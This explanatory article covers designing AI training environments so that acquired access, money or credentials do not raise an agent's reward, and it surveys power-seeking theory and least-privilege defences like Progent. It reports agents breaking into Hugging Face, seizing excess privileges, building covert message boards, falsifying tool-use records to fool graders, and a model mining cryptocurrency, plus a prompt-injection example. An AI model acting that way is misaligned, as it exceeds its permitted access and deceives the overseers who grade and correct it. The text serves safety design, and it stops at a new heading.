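# Designing AI training environments so that acquired influence does not raise the reward

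## How does acquired influence come to raise an AI agent's reward?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model connected to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching, running commands, sending messages and filling in forms. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. During a task, an agent can also acquire things it wasn't given for that task, such as a password in an old file, unspent money, a helpful clerk's phone number or time on somebody else's server. If these things raise the score, training teaches the model to look for more of them.

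A model with that habit would be risky to trust with real accounts and money, and some researchers fear much greater harm from very capable systems that gather power. Designers of training environments can work against the habit in at least five ways: grant only the access a task needs, penalize the agent for what it acquires, score results per unit of resources used, take back everything it acquired when the attempt ends, or hide the gains from the grader. Each method interferes with some step between acquiring something and getting a higher score.

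### How a score becomes a habit

Most language model training uses a fixed body of text, but in reinforcement learning the model acts and learns from the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as the basis of modern reasoning models. The *environment* is the simulated or real setting in which the agent trains, including its tools, data, rules and scoring. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to the final score. The *policy* is what the agent has learned to do in each situation. A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives the episode a numerical score, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

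For language-model agents a common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The trainer runs the same task several times and works out for each episode

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how far the group's rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the actions in that episode more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. The method applies a single advantage to every action in the episode, so a brilliant move and a pointless detour get the same credit if they occur in the same successful attempt.

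*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps agents took early in training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. About 65.3% of the steps in successful episodes did not meaningfully advance the task, but all of them received positive credit. About 22.0% of the steps in failed episodes did advance it, and training penalised them anyway. *TRIAGE* (2026) likewise criticises standard GRPO for reinforcing redundant and even harmful actions whenever the agent recovers and eventually succeeds.

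Much of this noise should cancel over thousands of episodes, because a useless step appears in failures about as often as in successes. Training still reinforces whatever tends to accompany a high score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its predictions on this tendency. It argues that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward.

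Assigning credit to each step more precisely helps reduce the noise. *TRIAGE* adds a second model that labels each step as decisive progress, useful exploration, harmless filler or regression, and adjusts the credit to match. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 79.6% to 87.5%. Cheng and colleagues credit a step by how far it shortens the distance to the goal. Neither method would keep training from reinforcing an acquisition that really helps. If a stolen password cuts ten steps to two, a distance measure counts the theft as progress, and more precise credit would reinforce it faster.

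### What counts as acquired

Influence here means anything that widens what an agent can do, such as money, permissions, credentials (logins and keys), contacts, computing power or reputation. An agent needs some influence to do anything, and whoever sets the task normally grants some, perhaps a budget, a mailbox and read access to a calendar. *Acquired influence*, or a *side gain*, is any influence the agent obtains during the task beyond that grant.

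Whether something is a side gain depends on whether the agent was granted it for the job, not on what kind of thing it is. An administrator's login is ordinary equipment if the employer issued it for the job, but a side gain if the agent found it in an old email. A side gain need not involve wrongdoing. If a hotel manager likes the agent's polite messages and offers it a standing discount, that is also a side gain.

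Acquired influence can raise an agent's reward by three routes. In the *use route*, the agent uses the influence to do better work or to cheat, which raises its score in the same episode. In the *carry-over route*, the influence lasts beyond the episode and raises scores in later or parallel episodes. In the *credit route*, the grader sees the influence and scores the episode higher for it, whether or not the work improved.

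### Booking a venue

An agent booking a conference venue could raise its reward by acquiring influence in three ways, shown here with invented figures. Using only the access it was given, the agent scores 70. It could also get an administrator's login to the venue's booking system, though the effort lowers the score by 2 points. With the login, the agent sees the real calendar and prices and makes a better booking, which adds 12 points. The grader reads the record of the episode and rewards the initiative with 3 more. If the login still works next time, it adds 5 points to a later episode.

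| Item | Route | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain booking | none | 70 |
| Effort of getting the login | none | −2 |
| Better booking | use | +12 |
| Grader's approval of the initiative | credit | +3 |
| **Score of the episode with the login** | | **83** |
| Help in a later episode | carry-over | +5 |

The gain is 13 points within the episode and 18 across episodes. The extra 5 points reinforce the original acquisition only if training credits an earlier episode for reward earned in a later one, which the GRPO formula above does not do by itself.

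The designer in this example wrote a rule to reward good bookings, and nobody decided to reward logins. The agent earns 12 of its 15 points through that rule, for a booking that really is better. Most acquisition is rewarded indirectly like this. A task can have a gain as its stated objective, as when a developer rewards an agent for trading profits, but an environment can reward acquisition without such an objective. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them as a by-product.

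In a small experiment by Langosco and co-workers, an agent earned reward only for opening boxes, and it needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so a key was always worth having. When the experimenters made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent went on competently collecting keys, though most no longer opened anything.

The credit route instead depends on what the grader can see and how it interprets what it sees. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that human raters were training to grab a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing, and earned the reward. A grader that treats resourcefulness as a sign of quality could make a milder version of the same mistake.

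When the trainer divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, it can reinforce a small gain as strongly as a large one. Suppose it runs the venue task four times. Three episodes use plain work and score 70, and one uses the login and scores 83. The average is 73.25 and the standard deviation is about 5.63, so the login episode gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If the login added 1 point instead of 13, the average would be 70.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, and the advantages would be the same. Scores in real groups also vary for other reasons, which can make a small gain matter less. But in an environment where plain episodes score nearly alike, a designer cannot count on a minor side gain being too small to matter.

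### The power-seeking theorems

The suspicion that acquiring influence helps an AI agent achieve its goals is older than language-model agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces it to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, serve almost any final goal. This is usually called *instrumental convergence*. The argument starts from the usefulness of power, as Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states explicitly, and does not depend on likening machines to ambitious humans.

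Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a world with a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows which action. A reward function attaches a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state as

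POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over possible reward functions R, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward that any policy could collect from state s onwards under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control, and the factor in front turns the total into something like a per-step average. Power is thus the value an agent could attain from s, averaged over the goals it might have.

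For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw, because the agent can only stay there. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

The main results concern what "most" reward functions favour, counting over all the ways of reshuffling a reward function's values among the states. Suppose the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after a second action, and the agent can reach neither set in any other way. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. This is because, for every reward function that favours the second action, swapping the values of its futures with those of their copy gives one that favours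 the first. A related result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Since shutdown is typically a state with no exit, most reward functions favour avoiding it for these agents.

A login fits this picture loosely, since it lets the agent do everything it could do before and more. But the theorems assume an optimal policy, a finite and fully observable world, and symmetries that irregular environments may lack. They also give equal weight to every reshuffling of a reward function, although designers try to write good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge all these limits. They also describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state of higher power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. Whether gaining power raises the reward therefore depends on the environment's layout and rewards.

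Later work moved from optimal agents towards trained ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing the reward can redirect the agent's choice, and found a tendency to seek power in a range of decision procedures. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) then examined how training affects this tendency. It defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The set usually contains more than one reward function. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran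 past it to the end.

Their theorem concerns such an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The agent never visited the states ahead during training, so any reshuffling of the rewards there leaves the goal compatible with training. Suppose the agent could carry on to any of n states that it can revisit indefinitely. For each goal under which shutdown is best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those n states gives a different goal under which carrying on is best. There are therefore at least n compatible goals that favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine such states.

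Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, future rewards count heavily, and nothing seen in training can be reached from the new situation.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the inference that an agent will pursue something because it is useful. Money would serve many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem implies that most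 reward functions favour counting sheep. If that conclusion seems silly, then the number of states on each side was a poor guide to behaviour. The 2019 model also leaves out training, so the result that most reshufflings of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown is of little use for predicting the behaviour of an agent whose values came from a particular course of learning.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that power is a convergent goal. He finds some truth in it but thinks it has limited use for prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Prediction is easier, he argues, when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but an agent with a venue login is far from that position.

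These objections seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts, but they do not affect the venue example. Its prediction uses one reward function and one comparison, 83 against 70, and does not involve counting possible goals. It also does not require the agent to have goals in any rich sense, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, regardless of what goes on inside the model. Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns states that training never reached, whereas if the login is inside the training environment, the scores there determine whether training strengthens the habit of taking it. Thorstad's objection that the theorems ignore the training environment is a reason to examine that environment closely.

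The little direct evidence on training is mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 saved stages of training. At each stage they gave it the same 76 prompts, on themes such as evading shutdown, hacking and copying itself, and had another model judge whether its answers showed power-seeking reasoning. The share that did was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after a round of training on preferred and rejected answers. It reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Between the 25.0% stage and the end of training, 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and 3 began to.

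So reinforcement learning does not automatically lead to power-seeking. The absolute numbers are uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak. The test also measures what a model writes when prompted, and it contains no money or logins to take. The reward in this kind of training comes from automatic checks, such as checks of answers to mathematics or coding problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this training may narrow a model's behaviour around what the checker rewards, without the open-ended pressure of broader settings.

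Ngo and colleagues cite results from such a setting, a range of text-based social games. The language models tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. The contrast between the studies is what one would expect if the effect depends on whether acquiring influence raises the reward in the given environment, but two studies with different models and measures are not enough to establish this.

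### Impossible, unprofitable, unwanted

"Stopping an agent from acquiring influence" can mean three things, and a measure that achieves one of them may do nothing for the others.

A designer can make acquisition impossible, which is the aim of granting an agent only the access its task needs. The agent then cannot reach an administrator's login in the venue's system, and the only score it can get is 70. This is the most dependable of the three approaches while the restriction holds, but the agent learns little from it. The agent never takes a login during this training, so an inclination to do so left over from earlier training can survive unchanged.

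A designer can leave the login within the agent's reach but make taking it lower the score. This requires removing more than 13 of the 15 points that come from use and credit, or adding a penalty of more than 13 points. Episodes in which the agent takes the login then score below the group average, and training makes them rarer. Charges, scores per unit of resources, returns at the end of the episode and a grader that cannot see the gains each change some part of this calculation. The safeguard has to work nearly always, because the effort of taking the login subtracts only 2 points. Suppose the safeguard cancels both benefits when it works, and fails in a share *p* of episodes. Taking the login then changes the average score by 13*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so training still favors taking it if *p* is above 2/15, or about 13%.

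The third aim is that the model should not "want" influence, meaning that it should have no lasting tendency to seek it, even in situations where training never penalized it. Rewards alone cannot ensure this. Suppose one policy leaves other people's logins alone and another takes them whenever it benefits from doing so. In a training environment where taking logins never brings a benefit, the two policies behave identically and earn identical rewards, so both are compatible with training in Krakovna and Kramar's sense. They behave differently only in a later job where taking a login does bring a benefit. Ngo and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, giving negative feedback when power-seeking is observed, may end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or poorly monitored, because power-seeking often produces results that earn reward.

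## Has training ever paid a model for access it was not given?

Yes, OpenAI has described at least two training episodes in which agents took access nobody gave them and earned reward for what they did with it. In July 2026, the company's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's investigation also reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found the rewarded behavior there. Separately, developers at Alibaba caught an agent called ROME mining cryptocurrency during training, but their account does not connect the mining with any reward.

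An agent can take access it was not given for many reasons, so the act alone proves little about its training. A break-in during an evaluation can show that a model has the habit, but not where the habit came from, because an evaluation measures the model without updating it.

### Two rewarded break-ins

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send test inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version produced the same outputs. It found a weakness in this arrangement, reached the original program and copied it into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether the rules allowed this, then moved on, writing "We just need solve. Fine." (OpenAI, *The Hugging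 Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

Another agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The interface offered no way to set the time. After searching its environment widely, the agent discovered that its browser ran with far more privileges than the task required. It used them to take full control of the system and changed the time directly. OpenAI reports that the model again received a positive reward in cases like this.

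The first episode is plain cheating, because a copied program is no evidence of programming skill. The second is harder to judge. The post ended up as instructed, and a human employee with administrator rights might have fixed the time in the same way. But nobody had given the agent those rights, and an agent that used only the access it was given would have failed. In both episodes the extra access raised the score by the use route.

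A task that an agent cannot finish within the rules can train it to break them. Under the group formula from the previous section, which OpenAI may or may not use, four attempts that keep to the rules and fail all score 0, so none beats the average and the model doesn't change. If one attempt breaks the rules and succeeds, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. That attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and training reinforces it.

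OpenAI did not set such tasks on purpose. It tries to repair faulty ones, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. It is now expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping.

Two isolated episodes would hardly matter in a training run of this size, so OpenAI used automated monitors to search the written reasoning from past training for similar behaviour. In one run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity, the monitors found a rising rate of out-of-bounds probing, mostly searches for hidden files or evaluation code, inspection of network and system settings, and tests of the available tools' limits. OpenAI says that training reinforced this behaviour and that it "may have contributed" to the model's use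 of similar techniques in July.

The hedge is appropriate. The rate of probing would be expected to rise if probing was rewarded, but it might also rise because a more capable model finds more holes to probe. OpenAI had also trained this model for persistence, and a persistent agent has more time to stray from its task. A second training run in which probing was never rewarded would separate these explanations, and OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The rewarded episodes show that the incentive existed, but how much of the rise it caused is uncertain.

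Much of what the monitors counted as cheating also had little to do with acquiring influence. OpenAI says the vast majority of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. It adds that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts during training.

### Finds that outlasted the episode

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, and in many training environments it gave them no internet access and no way to contact one another. But it had given them shared credentials to an internal service for fetching software packages, and the agents used this service as a message board.

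According to OpenAI, the process began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but left a file on the service. Four days later an agent that lacked a protein data file wrote a note asking others to upload it. Agents in other episodes found such notes and added their own. They did not have to break in, because the shared credentials already let them write to the service. By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

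This is the carry-over route, in which a technique or credential that one agent discovered remained available to agents in later and parallel episodes. OpenAI says that in rare cases agents learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced their use. Over the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI does not report how much reward the channels brought.

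The reward would in any case have gone mainly to agents that received help. An agent scores higher in its own episode if it reads a useful note and finishes its task, or if it posts a question and gets an answer in time. An agent that posts a find for others earns nothing for it, and the group formula could even penalize it. Suppose four agents attempt the same task. One spends its effort on a helpful post and fails, while the other three read the post and succeed. The scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the helper's advantage is about −1.73.

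Direct reward explains why agents would read a message board better than it explains why they would post to one. OpenAI has another explanation for the communication. It trains some models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit of cooperating spread to agents without the tool. Many of the first notes were reminders that an agent had left for itself, and other agents found them and inferred that they were not alone.

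### The July evaluation

OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July after heavy agent traffic brought it down. The rebuild erased the messages, though the leaders of the response did not yet understand what the board was. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. By 8 July agents had built a new message board.

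Impossible tasks again played a large part. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. An unsolved task was thus more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also cites the benchmark creators' estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw. If that estimate and OpenAI's 22% are both right, models must have obtained some flags by other means.

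OpenAI concludes that the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' evaluation score. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But agents had read the benchmark's published paper and assumed in their reasoning that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Most agents that joined the attack did so to learn how the scoring worked.

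Any reward for using access the main model had not been given would therefore have come from earlier training. The model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet, so rewarded episodes from that period could have shaped its behaviour in July.

Some of that behaviour looks like a general tendency to seek influence. OpenAI reports that certain agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own attempts. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

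An agent that deliberately wrecks its own attempt is not simply maximising its own score. It may be carrying a trained habit into a setting where the habit no longer helps, like the agent in the previous section that kept collecting keys when few boxes were left to open. It may also have been following instructions from other agents. In one case, an agent recognised in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and held back. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission. Some agents refused to join the attack. In a shorter post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials among the reasons agents gave for joining, but the most common reason was to learn how to trick the scorer.

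### What outsiders could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the messages on the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

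Wijk and colleagues have much stronger evidence about what happened in July than about what caused it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI removed some details of its training from the published report. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took requests from strangers, but the investigators could not look into this further.

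The volume of text also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to helper agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run the same model. The helpers made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no helper lie to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

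The claim that training rewarded access the model was not given therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. The two episodes are credible, because the company had little to gain by inventing rewarded break-ins in its own training. The size of the effect is less certain, because nobody outside the company has examined the training data that would show it.

Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained their models to be better at hacking, and argues that reinforcement learning naturally creates temptations to misbehave. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed do not by themselves show what training had rewarded, because they happened during evaluations. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access.

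### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an open agent model, built mainly for programming and trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME's developers learned of its misbehaviour when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred, they compared the times with their training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

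The agent diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining, and in one instance it opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Nobody prompted it to do either, and the team says the tasks did not require it.

The team's description of the training mentions no reward for the mining or the outside connection. The reward was positive only when an episode passed all the unit tests, automatic checks of whether the finished code works. Mined coins do not themselves make code pass a test, and the team does not report that the agent spent any money or used the outside connection to solve a task.

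Mining could still have picked up credit by accident. ROME's training method divides an episode into chunks, most of which end with the use of a tool, and gives each chunk

credit = γ^Δ × final reward

where Δ is the number of chunks between it and the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ were 0.95, for instance, a chunk of mining ten steps before a successful finish would receive about 60% of the final reward. But *Let It Flow* does not report whether the mining episodes passed their tests. Even if some did, such accidents should largely cancel over many episodes unless mining made success more likely, and there is no obvious way in which it could.

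The timing of the ROME violations is another reason to doubt that training strongly reinforced them. Strongly reinforced behaviour should become more frequent, but the ROME team saw the violations recur intermittently, with no clear pattern over time, whereas OpenAI's monitors found that probing increased. This is weak evidence, because a count of firewall alerts is a crude measure and the ROME team published no rate of mining per episode.

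Impossible tasks are also less likely to be the cause here than at OpenAI. The team chose about 2,000 reinforcement learning tasks of moderate difficulty, judged by how often other models and an earlier version of ROME passed them. It removed tasks whose descriptions did not match their tests and tasks that depended on unreliable outside services.

Instrumental convergence might explain the behaviour. The developers call it an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that it served some purpose, but they do not identify one. ROME may instead have reproduced a routine from its earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on a large body of text and code, including about 300 billion tokens of agent behaviour that stronger models had generated. The published account does not establish which explanation is right, and the case is better evidence that agents can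 acquire things during training than that training rewards them for doing so.

The reward also did not penalize ROME for mining. It counted only passed tests, so an episode with mining scored the same as one without it if both produced working code. In response, the team built tasks with hidden security traps and wrote example solutions that avoided them, for use in later training.

### What left each route open

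Some of the openings lay in the access that agents had, and others in what the graders checked.

| Case | Side gain | Evidence of reward | Route | What left it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied software library | Access to the hidden original | Positive reward in that episode | Use | A test interface that exposed the original, and a grader that accepted a copy |
| Altered post time | Full control of the system | Positive reward | Use | A requirement that no permitted tool could meet, and a browser with excessive rights |
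| Message board in training | Contacts, techniques and internet access | OpenAI reports reinforcement but no amounts | Carry-over, then use | A shared service that agents could write to and that kept their messages between episodes |
| Hugging Face attack | Credentials and control of servers | None, and no better evaluation score | Attempted use, with carry-over between agents | Unsolvable tasks, large budgets and the shared service |
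| ROME's mining and outside connection | Computing power and remote access | None reported | None shown | Processors and outside addresses within the agent's reach |

Even if OpenAI had scored every answer perfectly in training, it could still have rewarded an agent for using a technique the agent had found on the board. Separate sandboxes did not prevent this carry-over, because they all connected to the same package service.

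The table has no example of the credit route because neither company reports a case in which a grader saw that an agent had gained access and gave it a higher score for that reason. In July, the agents were instead concerned that a grader would see how they had obtained the flag and mark them down. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of tool use in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the examples they noticed were small tests. OpenAI also found models trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to mislead automated graders. It says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the record of tool use changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

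## What does it achieve to give an agent only the access its task needs?

An agent with only the access its task needs cannot reach most side gains, and training cannot reinforce gains the agent never makes. This rule would have removed two of the openings that OpenAI's agents used: a browser with far more rights than its task required, and a package service that agents could write to as well as read. The protection lasts only as long as the restriction holds. An agent may use permitted access for another purpose, and if it finds a gap that raises its score, training reinforces using that gap.

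### A rule for shared computers

Security engineers call this rule *least privilege*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as having every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold any given privilege. The rule grew out of early computers that many people used at once. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer first published a set of design principles in 1974, based on his experience with one such system, Multics.

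Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. An agent in training is such a user, since it has a real account and a real job to do.

Two of their other principles matter almost as much here. The first is to list what is allowed and block everything else, rather than list what is forbidden. If a designer forgets to allow something, somebody's work fails and the mistake soon comes to light, but if the designer forgets to forbid something, the access stays open and perhaps nobody notices. The second is to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, because information can pass through anything shared. Half a century later, OpenAI's agents passed information this way when they turned their package service into a message board.

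### The venue task in a narrow sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. Software outside the model checks each action against the limits, so the restriction does not depend on the model's good behaviour. For the agent that books a conference venue, a designer might choose these settings:

| Restriction | Setting for the venue task | What stays out of reach |
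|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Search venues, send a booking request, email listed venues | The command line, other people's mailboxes |
| Allowed files | The event brief and the budget | Old emails that contain logins |
| Allowed network addresses | The venues' public booking pages | Administrator pages, outside servers |
| Short-lived credentials | A login that expires with the episode | The same account in a later episode |
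| Spending cap | $5,000, payable only to listed venues | Money for any other purpose |
| No shared writable services | A private copy of every service | Notes and techniques from other episodes |

Expiring credentials are an old idea too. Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords that expire after a set date or number of uses, which makes a stolen one less valuable. A spending cap is a blunter tool than a charge on each purchase, because it doesn't discourage spending below the limit.

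With these settings the agent has no administrator's login to find, so it cannot gain the 12 points from a better booking (the use route), the 3 points from an impressed grader (the credit route) or the 5 points in a later episode (the carry-over route). Its only remaining option is the plain booking, which scores 70. The designer closes all three routes without needing to know which would have added the most points.

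An agent with only the access its task needs can still acquire some influence. If it needs email to book a room, a hotel manager who likes its messages can offer it a standing discount. An allow-list can limit whom the agent writes to, but it cannot prevent those recipients from offering favors.

### Finding the minimum

For a narrow task, a designer can find the minimum access by experiment. The designer runs the task many times with generous access in a safe setting and records which tools, files and addresses the successful attempts used. The designer then removes everything else and runs the task again to check that the success rate holds.

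A person has to check that each success in the record was legitimate. In OpenAI's task with the altered post time, the successful attempts used full control of the system, so a designer who trusted the record would have granted the access that should be removed. Successful attempts also include many useless steps, so a list of everything the agent touched will be too long. Removing the items one at a time and rerunning the task shows which ones the agent needs.

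Rare needs cause the opposite error. Suppose 5% of successful attempts require a certain tool. The chance that it never appears in *n* successful runs is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 runs and 5% for 60. A 5% chance of missing a single tool may be acceptable, but if a task has ten such needs, independent of one another, 60 runs will miss at least one of them about 38% of the time.

This method fails for open-ended tasks because what the agent needs depends on what it discovers along the way. "Do what Alice's email asks" could require almost any tool in the office. If the designer allows them all, the agent's access is barely restricted. A short list makes some versions of the task impossible to complete unless the agent bypasses the restriction.

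### Permissions that change during the task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) address this problem for agents in ordinary use. Their system, also called Progent, checks every tool call an agent makes against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule covers the details of the call as well as the name of the tool, so it can allow a message to one person and block the same message to another. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and sends the agent an error explaining why.

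In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's email. The first rules let the agent search for that email and do nothing else. The task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Alice's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

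The model that proposes changes to the agent's permissions could also be misled by the planted instruction. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that solves formal logic problems, to check whether a change would allow anything new. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's access and asks for approval before widening it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. On both, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. These figures assume a careless user who approves every request for wider access. When a person reviewed the rules and the requests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.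 Only 6% of the proposed changes widened the agent's access, so the reviewer had few requests to consider.

A cruder defence in the same comparison used a model to identify which tools the task needed and removed the others. It reduced task completion more and blocked fewer attacks because it could only allow or remove whole tools. For example, an agent that needs to email Alice can still email everyone. This is a good reason for designers of training environments to limit recipients, amounts and file names as well as tools.

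The experiments tested attacks on models that were already trained, mainly the 2024 model GPT-4o, and did not train any agent under the restrictions. Much of the result should still apply to side gains, because Progent checks only the tool call, so it blocks a forbidden payment whether a stranger or the agent itself had the idea. The evidence is weaker for gains that an agent makes by reading. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, since agents use them to plan. In a training environment, an agent with that freedom could find a password in an old email, and only the rules on later calls would keep it from using the password.

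*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that a malicious tool result could cause the update step to loosen the restrictions. Shi and colleagues tested attacks aimed at that step, with every request approved, and found that they succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks. Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench occurred because the harmful tool's name and description closely resembled those of a tool the task might plausibly need.

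### Training on a stored copy of the web

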